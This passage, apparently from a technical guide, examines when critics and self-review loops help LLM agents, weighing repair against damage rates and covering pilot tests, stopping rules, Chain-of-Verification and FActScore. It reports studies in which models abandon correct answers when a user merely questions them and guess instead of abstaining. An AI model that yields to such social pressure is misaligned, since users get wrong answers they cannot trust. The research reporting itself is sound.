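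A perfect critic would interrupt only the runs that were going to fail, so the damage rate would be zero and the gain would be p·r, the failure rate times the repair rate. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling for rollback on HotpotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Dividing these gains by the models' failure rates gives repair rates of 18%, 16% and 11%. More than four in five failures would remain, because undoing an action does not supply the fact or idea that the agent lacked.

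Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would gain more, at 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. These figures are an upper limit because they assume the better run is always recognised. When the researchers used their critic to choose between a successful and a failed run, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, but these are too few cases to show whether the method works.

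Feedback about a specific fault can do better than a general warning. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a detector looked for tool calls that had failed without an error message, and the harness added the finding to the tool's result. With MiniMax M3, completed tasks rose from 5 to 20 out of 80, as 17 failures became successes and 2 successes became failures. That is a repair rate of 23% and a damage rate of 40%. At those rates, the feedback breaks even when the agent would otherwise fail 64% of tasks, and this agent failed 94%. However, the damage rate is very uncertain because it is based on only five initial successes.

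### A pilot test on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial before a builder switches a critic on:

1. Collect 50 to 100 tasks of the kind the agent will handle, and settle on the critic and the type of intervention.
2. Run every task with the critic off and with it on, under the same conditions.
3. Count the tasks in each of the four cells.
4. Calculate p, r, d and the break-even failure rate d/(r + d).
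5. Switch the critic on only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

In the pilot, Qwen failed 89% of 50 ALFWorld tasks without intervention (p = 0.89). Intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.12) and broke 56% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.56). With these rates, the critic helps only if the failure rate is above d/(r + d) = 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so it passed the test. The expected gain, pr − (1 − p)d, is about 4.5 points, and rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot. On all 202 tasks, however, rollback gained at most 2.1 points.

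These rates are less certain than they look. The percentages match three runs of each task, in which the critic repaired 16 of 134 failures and damaged 9 of 16 successes. If the runs were independent, 95% confidence intervals would be about 7% to 19% for the repair rate and 33% to 77% for the damage rate. The break-even rate could then be anywhere from 64% to 91%. The measured failure rate of 89% is inside that range, so the pilot did not rule out harm. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, which adds to the uncertainty.

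A pilot with a strong agent produces few failures for the critic to repair. In the running example, an agent with 80% success has about 10 failures and 40 successes in a 50-task pilot. One such pilot in five would show no repairs, and one in eight would show no losses. A pilot with one repair and two losses would put the break-even failure rate at 33%, and one with three repairs and one loss would put it at 8%. Because the agent fails 20% of the time, the builder would leave the critic off after the first result and switch it on after the second.

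Reitich's estimates add half a case to the number of changes and one case to the total, so zero repairs out of 10 becomes 4.5% instead of 0%. This avoids implausible rates of exactly 0% or 100% but adds no evidence. An agent's results also vary from run to run without a critic, so some apparent repairs and losses are due to chance. These tend to cancel out in the net change, but they inflate both the repair rate and the loss rate. Running the agent a second time without the critic shows how many tasks change by chance.

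A 50-task pilot is good at detecting large harm, since a loss of 26 points, like MiniMax's, would mean about 13 fewer successes. It can't confirm a gain of two or three points, and its repair and damage rates may not carry over to other tasks. For example, Vasudev and colleagues report a repair rate of 12% and a damage rate of 35% for MiniMax across HotpotQA and GAIA together. At MiniMax's HotpotQA failure rate, those figures would predict a loss of 18 points, but the measured loss was 26.

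### When to stop a loop

A builder should not start the loop if the failure rate is below break-even. Above break-even, each round in theory gains 1 − r − d times as much as the one before. For the agent that starts at 50%, the gains are 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.6 points, while each round costs about the same. The builder should stop when the next gain is worth less than the cost of another call.

Measured gains often shrink faster than that. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), they were close to zero after the first revision, and *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that models needed at most two passes to fix most of the programs they could fix. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through a third round. One or two rounds is a reasonable limit unless a pilot shows more are worthwhile.

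Many loops run until the critic finds nothing wrong. This is risky if the critic has no outside information, because it may never stop reporting problems, and each round can damage a correct answer. If the damage rate is 5% per round, a correct answer has only a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that models kept reporting bugs in correct programs. Some of their loops alternated endlessly between a correct and an incorrect program, so the final result depended on which round was last. The harness can save every version and stop when one repeats.

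*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes ending the revision loop when consecutive drafts have nearly the same meaning, which a program estimates by comparing numerical representations of the text. This saves model calls both on drafts that are already good and on drafts that more revision won't fix. But similarity between drafts is not evidence that they are right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

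An outside score allows a better rule. The harness can keep the best-scoring version, so a lower-scoring revision never replaces it and the only reason to stop is to save compute. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, prove that under certain conditions the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. The main condition is that the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. They tested the rule on 50 programming tasks with three models, using a score that combined speed and memory use and was zero if the code failed its tests. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and stopping at the threshold worked better than any fixed number of rounds they tried. A revision can still introduce an error that the score doesn't measure, such as a bug the tests miss.

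Before a critic interrupts a run, it is useful to predict whether the interruption will repair it. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which failed runs would succeed at the next stage of intervention, and it reached an AUROC of 0.945. Even a simpler policy, which sent every failed run and no others to the next stage, lost fewer than one success per 100 cases. These results are upper bounds because the researchers evaluated the policies on the same runs that defined success. The harness also needs a reliable way to detect failed runs.

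An agent may also recover from an error without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tried to predict when this would happen, and with a Kimi model, 71% of the errors predicted to persist did so. Intervening in the other 29% would have disturbed runs that were going to recover.

Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in an agent's first two steps. They estimate that waiting regains 2 to 3 points where early interruptions do harm. But waiting can also remove the benefit of intervening. Interventions had helped Qwen on ALFWorld, but when they were allowed only late in the run, its success rate was 5.8% with warnings, the same as without a critic, and 4.3% with rollback.

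In the ports job, the harness can apply the stopping rule to each number separately. For port B, it checks that the sentence the agent quotes is on the saved page and contains both the number and the year 2024. If so, the harness accepts the number without sending it back for revision. If not, the agent searches again, and after a second failed search the harness records "not found".

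## Asking a model to review its own answer with no new information

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model that reviews its own draft without outside evidence corrects more answers than it makes worse.

### The early gains and what inflated them

The dispute began when Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points from Self-Refine. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested a similar loop on reasoning questions, where other studies had found gains. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds.

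In one version of the loop, the harness compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA, whose questions the models had to answer from memory in this experiment.

| Model | Test | One answer | Review with the answer key | Two reviews without it |
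|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the loop could never change a right answer, so even random guessing would raise a multiple-choice score. Without the key, accuracy fell in all six cases. Some of the drops are too small to mean much. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the larger sets, so a two-point drop is four questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so a request to review the answer can push the model towards one of them.

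Huang and colleagues also repeated a Self-Refine experiment in which the model writes text containing a list of given words. Self-Refine reported a rise in score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%. Adding the self-correction loop lowered the score to 75.1% and used seven calls.

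Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar flaws across the literature. Some studies gave the self-correction loop access to the correct answers. Others made the first attempt needlessly poor, for example by asking for harmless text only at the review stage, or by letting the critic search the web but not the model that wrote the first answer. Few studies included a baseline that used the same amount of computation, which can change the conclusion. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other on GSM8K, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy using nine replies, while a majority vote over nine separate replies reached 88.2%.

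Kamoi and colleagues' survey of work up to May 2024 concludes that no major study had fairly shown a prompted model improving its own answers in general tasks, except where answers are much easier to check than to produce. Models could usually revise well once they had reliable feedback, so the survey identifies writing that feedback as the bottleneck. Kamoi and colleagues add that most of the studies, including the negative ones, used simple review prompts, so better prompts might improve the results.

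### Gains where checking is easy

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks that might suit self-review and tested five newer models on them. Self-review succeeded most clearly on Boolean satisfiability. In this task, the model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x5" and must set every variable to true or false so that each clause contains at least one true item. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only takes a pass through the list.

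For satisfiability and some word games, the researchers had the model answer, then revise its answer given the task and its earlier reply. For harder reasoning questions, they added a separate step in which the model wrote a critique before revising. Some of these questions came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task. The table gives accuracy before and after review, and the share of all questions on which the review turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

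| Model | Satisfiability | Turned right / wrong | BBEH, multiple choice | Turned right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5% / 2.1% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 8.5% / 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% / 0% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8% / 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5% / 0.4% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 7.0% / 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6% / 0.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 15.5% / 9.8% |
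| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0% / 0% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0% / 2.9% |

On the 234 satisfiability problems, Mistral corrected 76 wrong answers and made only 5 right answers wrong. On the 400 multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 51 wrong answers but made 53 right answers wrong. Its accuracy barely changed, even though the review altered the outcome on about a quarter of the questions.

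The satisfiability gains are large, but reviewing may not account for all of them. The review prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one, which the first prompt lacked. Stav and colleagues made sure that the review prompt added no facts or constraints, but a method of checking is also help, and a fair first prompt could have included it. The study also has no baseline that uses the same amount of compute, so a second independent attempt or a longer first one might have improved the results as much.

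Scores on open-ended BBEH questions also improved, by between 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.7 for DeepSeek. The researchers had two language models rate each of the 23 tasks from 1 to 100 for how easily an answer can be verified, then compared the ratings with the average gain across the five models. Tasks with more easily verified answers tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated). Ratings of how much reasoning each task needs had a correlation of 0.54 with the gains.

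Counting objects, which the raters considered easy to verify, gained 10.1 points. Recommending films, which they considered nearly impossible to verify, lost 4.3. But logic puzzles of the "who owns the zebra" kind gained the most, 16.2 points, with a verifiability rating of only 36, and the most verifiable task, matching brackets, gained just 3.1. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. Verifiability is therefore a useful guide to where a review might work, but it cannot replace testing on the task itself.

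A gain can also come from reshuffling uncertain answers. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 22 right answers to 27 after review. It kept 5 of its original 22 right answers, changed the other 17 to wrong ones and corrected 22 that had been wrong. Its initial score of 11% may be worse than guessing, in which case even random changes can raise it.

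### Research decisions and medical questions

Many of an agent's decisions are hard to check the way one can check a clause. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 248 moments when a senior researcher had corrected the plan of an agent running a scientific project. Five models from 2026 read the project's record and chose between the agent's plan and the corrected one. The researchers then asked each model twice to reconsider both options carefully, telling it that it could keep or change its choice.

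Each review covered 2,480 choices because every model received every case twice, once with the options in each order. The first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, which raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. The second corrected 264 and introduced 305, which lowered accuracy to 42.3%.

The first gain was 4.8 points, but switching the same number of choices at random would have gained about 6.3. About 970 of the initial choices were right and 1,510 were wrong. Review changed 28% of the wrong choices (the repair rate) and 31% of the right ones (the damage rate). It helped only because most initial choices were wrong and, with two options, changing a wrong choice always makes it right. Nearly all of the gain came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which rose from 29.2% to 52.0% and then fell back to 42.7%.

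A model can correct its answer in one review and undo the correction in the next. In one project, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of programming tasks, and the agent wanted to try a larger model. The corrected plan was to check the scoring program, which turned out to be faulty. Claude Opus 5 first chose to try the larger model. In its first review, it questioned the zeros and switched to the corrected plan. In its second, it went back to the larger model, claiming that two scoring methods were similar, which the project's code contradicts.

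These rates don't describe research decisions in general, because Sun and colleagues kept cases on which the models' answers varied. The models could also reread the project files during a review, so they may have found evidence they had missed, but reconsidering still did not reliably help.

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested two OpenAI models from 2024, each of which reviewed its answers up to ten times, stopping when it rated its answer satisfactory. On 1,273 questions from US licensing exams, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% for GPT-4o and from 74.8% to 76.0% for GPT-4o-mini. On 500 questions about research abstracts, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0% for GPT-4o and from 71.6% to 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini. On 244 questions from Spanish specialist exams, GPT-4o got two fewer answers right and GPT-4o-mini's score stayed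 the same. None of these changes would justify a review loop, and extra rounds did not reliably make them larger.

### Failing to find the error

One explanation for these results is that the model cannot tell its wrong answers from its right ones. The medical study supports this explanation. GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its first answers on every test, but it was wrong on 29% of the questions about research abstracts. It must therefore have accepted about half or more of its wrong answers to those questions on first review.

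Zhang found an even more permissive reviewer, OLMo-3-7B, among 29 open-weight models. It reviewed its answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems by replying KEEP or CHANGE, and the harness kept the answer if the reply was unclear. Only 533 of the answers were right, yet the model explicitly kept 869, so it approved at least 336 wrong ones. The review changed none of the answers. Keeping answers by default protects the right ones, but it also leaves the wrong ones in place if the model never asks for a change.

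*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tried to measure error detection separately from repair. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as incorrect, and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, but they repaired similar shares, 27% and 29%. These results don't establish that detecting errors hardly matters, because the study reviewed only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100% on detection. Claude may also have repaired errors by solving the problem again.

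When the models in the same study had to name the step containing the error before correcting it, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell to 15% and Claude's to 13%. The paper concludes that this hurt all three models it tested, but its figures show DeepSeek's repairs rising from 5 to 8 out of 30. A model that named the wrong step could have gone on to correct that step instead of the faulty one. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' view that unreliable feedback is what limits self-correction.

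### Changing an answer because someone questioned it

A request to check an answer can itself suggest that the answer is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by having a simulated user challenge ten models' answers on seven classification tasks, without offering any argument or evidence. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of about 17 points.

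Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes were better than random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its score still fell 6.4 points because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

Comparing differently worded challenges is the best test of this explanation. If the models only lacked the ability to find errors, two challenges that offer no evidence should lower scores by about the same amount. But "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered scores by 7.2 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. Mentioning a teacher who had called the answer wrong lowered them by 22.8. A model that gives way to a disagreeing user is responding to social pressure in the prompt, and a review step in a harness can leave that pressure out.

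Neutral wording reduces the loss of accuracy from self-review but does not eliminate it. Zhang gave 11 open models five different review prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and held the first answers fixed. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger instructions to switch answers added more new errors than corrections. Prompt wording also mattered in Huang and colleagues' older experiment, where a single review lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 58.0% with one prompt and to 43.5% with another.

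This explanation doesn't explain the medical results, where GPT-4o seldom changed an answer. Approving too much and revising too much are different faults, and a builder can tell them apart by counting how often the review changes an answer. In Stav and colleagues' version of the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, so the review was generating second attempts rather than selecting which clues needed repair. The model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

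### The blind spot for a model's own text

A model may also miss an error in its own reply that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same false statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user but finished its own reply without correcting the error.

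Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when an error was in the user's message and 28% of the time when the same error was in its own answer, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the error is identical in both conditions.

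The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, some of them trivial, so it is not the share of their own mistakes that models miss. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have corrected these mistakes but did not. The rest may include errors they lacked the knowledge to find, so the blind spot has been shown to account for only a small share of natural mistakes.

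The planted-error test also includes no request to review, so the model has to start checking unprompted, in the middle of its reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. An explicit review step also triggers a check, so it should already remove much of this problem. The blind spot is therefore a reason to prompt for a review, but it doesn't explain well why prompted reviews fail.

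### A review in a fresh session

If models judge other people's text better than their own, a builder could hide a draft's origin by pasting it into a new session. The new session would also lack the plans and explanations that might make a mistake look reasonable. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

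The score was F1, which combines the share of reported problems that match a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

| Review | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One review in the original session | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| A second review in the original session | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Fresh session with the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Fresh session with the draft only | 28.6% | 27.1% |

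Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its advantage over a single same-session review was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The paper's first version had reported an advantage over both. Song later excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results, and Song could not confirm that the model had produced them. Without that run, the advantage over a single review disappeared.

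Another weakness of the comparison is that the fresh sessions reviewed the Korean material in English, while the original sessions reviewed it in Korean, and the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions. It is unclear which kind of session this difference favored. In both kinds, the reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors, and most of the problems it reported matched no planted error, though some of those may have been real faults. A fresh session has little downside for a builder who wants a second look, and it needs a much shorter context, but it is unlikely to make the reviewer accurate.

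### Whether stronger models correct less

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* claims that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek answered 94% correctly and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and fixed 45 of its 168 errors (27%). Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%).

Thirty errors are too few to establish a difference. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. Even if the difference is real, it may not mean that DeepSeek is worse at correcting errors, because the three models were repairing different ones. DeepSeek had already solved the problems that were only moderately hard for GPT-3.5, so only the hardest remained.

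Suppose GPT-3.5 failed all 30 problems that DeepSeek failed, plus 138 easier ones. Suppose also that each model repairs 17% of its errors on the hard problems, and that GPT-3.5 repairs 29% of its errors on the easier ones. GPT-3.5 would then make about 45 repairs, which matches its actual result, even though the two models repair hard errors at the same rate. The paper's explanation, that strong models make "deeper" errors, is similar. A proper test would compare repair rates on problems that every model got wrong.

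Stav and colleagues' results do not consistently support the claim. On multiple-choice BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 25% of its errors and changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, while Mistral corrected 12% and changed 35%. On the open-ended questions, Mistral corrected a larger share of its errors than Gemini did, about 15% compared with about 9%.

### Models trained to check while they reason

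Models can also be trained to correct themselves. Kamoi and colleagues found that fine-tuning works when there is plenty of training data, often more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Zhang notes that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to verify and revise its answers. The best-known example is SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind. Such training can reward revisions that reach the right answer, which gives the model outside information that a prompted self-review lacks.

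Tsui's data suggest that training on examples containing corrections reduces the blind spot. In several common datasets for training ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%, even on mathematics, though very few of the examples were mathematical. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

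Adding "Wait" to a model without reasoning training had much the same effect on planted errors. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after such errors rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. A reasoning model therefore already does much of the reviewing and revising that Self-Refine assigned to separate calls before it gives its answer.

A separate review afterwards has less to add. Zhang found that when Phi-4-reasoning-plus reviewed its answers on GSM8K, it corrected 27 and made 31 correct ones wrong. Another reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gained 6.5 percentage points on the same test by correcting 130 answers and making 44 wrong. Some of the difference may come from how many tokens the models had for their first attempt. Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its token limit on 650 of 1,319 problems, so a second pass in such tests may partly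 just finish interrupted work, which a builder can also do by raising the limit.

However, more reasoning does not reliably fix poor judgement. In Sun and colleagues' test of research decisions, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised four models' scores by between 1 and 6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by almost 7. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including reasoning ones, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy. This is a correlation, and hard questions may cause both the length and the errors.

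### What is left for a separate review

A developer could have the model review only the answers that seem to need it. Zhang trained a classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision, using only signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the classifier raised it to 86.0%. For a Qwen3 coding model on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier left the answers alone, so accuracy did not improve. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records do not show that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

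It is usually better to improve the first prompt before adding a review call. Any useful instruction in the review prompt, such as to check each clause, should also be in the first prompt. The builder can then test whether a review call still improves the answer more than using the same number of tokens for a longer first attempt or a vote among several answers.

In the ports job, a critic with only the request and the draft can check whether the three numbers add up to the total, whether each has a source, and whether all three are for 2024. The prompt should list these checks and include a plain statement that the draft may be correct. It should not include a check of whether port B's count is right, because the critic does not have the page.

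## Checking factual claims one at a time

A critic without port B's page cannot look up the passenger count, but it can prompt the model for the count again, separately from the draft. If the two counts differ, at least one is wrong. Fact-checking methods that work this way combine task chaining with critique. They split a draft into individual claims, check each claim in its own step and rewrite the draft using the results.

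### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model carry out four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer to the request.
2. It reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's factual claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the answers.

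In one of their examples, ChatGPT had to name politicians born in New York City. The draft began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, the model answered Chicago, Queens and Boston, and the final list kept only Trump of the three.

Step 3 has several versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, a new call answers all the questions without the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, but it answers each question in a separate call so that the answers cannot influence each other.

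Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to repeat what is already in its context. If the draft wrongly gives 2.6 million passengers for port B, a model that can see it is likely to repeat that figure, and the check then confirms the error. Yes/no questions cause the same problem because they include the number being checked, as in "Did port B handle 2.6 million passengers?" An open question, such as "How many passengers did port B handle?", leaves it out. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether it was right or wrong. In one of their tests, final precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

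A badly chosen question can also cast doubt on a true claim. In the paper's example of comparing answers, the draft mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas. The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the paper treats the model's answer, 1836, as inconsistent with the draft. But both dates are correct, because they refer to different events.

### How many correct facts the method lost

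The experiments used Llama 65B, a model from 2023, without web search. The first task was to list people with a given profession born in a given city, and the researchers compared the model's lists with the Wikidata database. A harder task was to list members of Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The table gives averages per question.

| Task | Method | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
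|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by city | Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| People by city | Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| People by city | Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| People by city | Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |
| Wikipedia categories | Draft only | 0.55 | 4.05 | 12% |
| Wikipedia categories | Joint | 0.30 | 1.69 | 15% |
| Wikipedia categories | Factored | 0.52 | 1.52 | 22% |

For the 56 questions about people, the drafts contained about 33 correct names and 165 wrong ones. After two-step verification, about 21 correct and 38 wrong names remained. The method removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the correct ones. The paper calls the loss of correct names relatively small, which is true in absolute numbers but not as a proportion.

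On the category lists, the factored version lost almost none of the correct names, while the joint version lost nearly half. This supports answering without seeing the draft, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the factored counts imply a precision of 25%, while the paper reports 22%.

Verification can also add correct facts. On 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, the factored version raised precision from 40% to 50%. It also raised recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 38% to 46%, which shorter answers alone could not have done.

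The method works when a model answers a direct question better than it writes a list. Only about 17% of the names the model listed in the first task were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. For example, it could often give Hillary Clinton's birthplace when asked directly, even though it had just put her on the wrong list.

### Scoring a text by its claims

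A biography or a research summary mixes true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole text says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each one against a chosen source. The score of a text is

(facts that the source supports) / (all facts in the text)

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in the texts it writes, excluding requests it declines. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

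In the original study, people checked biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. Facts were less often right if they were about lesser-known people or came later in a biography.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used an automatic version of this score to test Chain-of-Verification on biographies. Multiplying the score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of supported and unsupported facts per biography:

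| Method | Facts | FActScore | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last version makes an extra call for each question to decide whether the answer contradicts the draft. It removed about half of the unsupported facts and lost only about half a supported fact per biography, the best trade-off in the paper. The plain factored version lost almost two supported facts per biography.

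The paper also reports that Llama with this method beat PerplexityAI, by 71.4% to 61.6%. But 61.6% is PerplexityAI's automatic score, about ten points below the 71.5% that human checkers gave it. ChatGPT's human and automatic scores were almost the same. The automatic scorer may therefore have underrated PerplexityAI, which used search, so the claimed win is doubtful.

### What claim-level scores miss

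Splitting a text can change its meaning. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of turning "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both fragments are true even if James was born in 1985.

Good splitters seldom make such mistakes on simple text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. All but one were faithful to the original, and the model had missed only three claims. Thirteen of the extracted claims could not stand alone, for example because of an unexplained "he". A separate checker that sees only "he moved there in 1998" can't verify the claim because it can't tell which person or place is meant.

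Later scoring methods try to clarify claims and choose which ones to check. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual* (2026), SAFE rewrites vague references and drops irrelevant claims before checking, but critics found that it also drops many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to make each one clear.

Other problems remain even with perfect splitting. FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong total in the ports paragraph counts no more than a wrong detail about a ferry. It also doesn't measure what a text leaves out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal fact-checking methods, points out that a text can mislead even when every claim in it is true.

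Suppose the model drafts the ports paragraph from memory and makes eight claims. The first four are background facts, such as port C being busiest in summer. The other four are the figures the user asked for, and two of them are wrong. The model gives port B's count as 2.6 million instead of 2.9 million, and the total as 8.2 million instead of 8.5 million.

| Version | Supported claims | Score | Requested figures right |
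|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 6 of 8 | 75% | 2 of 4 |
| First five claims only | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Draft with both errors corrected | 8 of 8 | 100% | 4 of 4 |

Cutting the draft after port A's count raises its score by 25 points, to the same score as the corrected draft, although nobody has checked anything and the user has lost a correct figure. A builder therefore needs at least one measure of how much of the required content the answer includes.

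Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether length alone could explain differences in their biography scores. Cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised its score only from 41.3% to 42.7%, so simple truncation is unlikely to explain their 15-point gain. A method could still raise its score by selectively dropping difficult facts, which may be the ones a user wants most.

### Right, wrong and withheld

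The most extreme way to shorten an answer is to abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess too often because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

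Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of L points, an answer that is right with probability p earns on average

p − (1 − p)·L

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which earns zero points, only if the probability p of being correct is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

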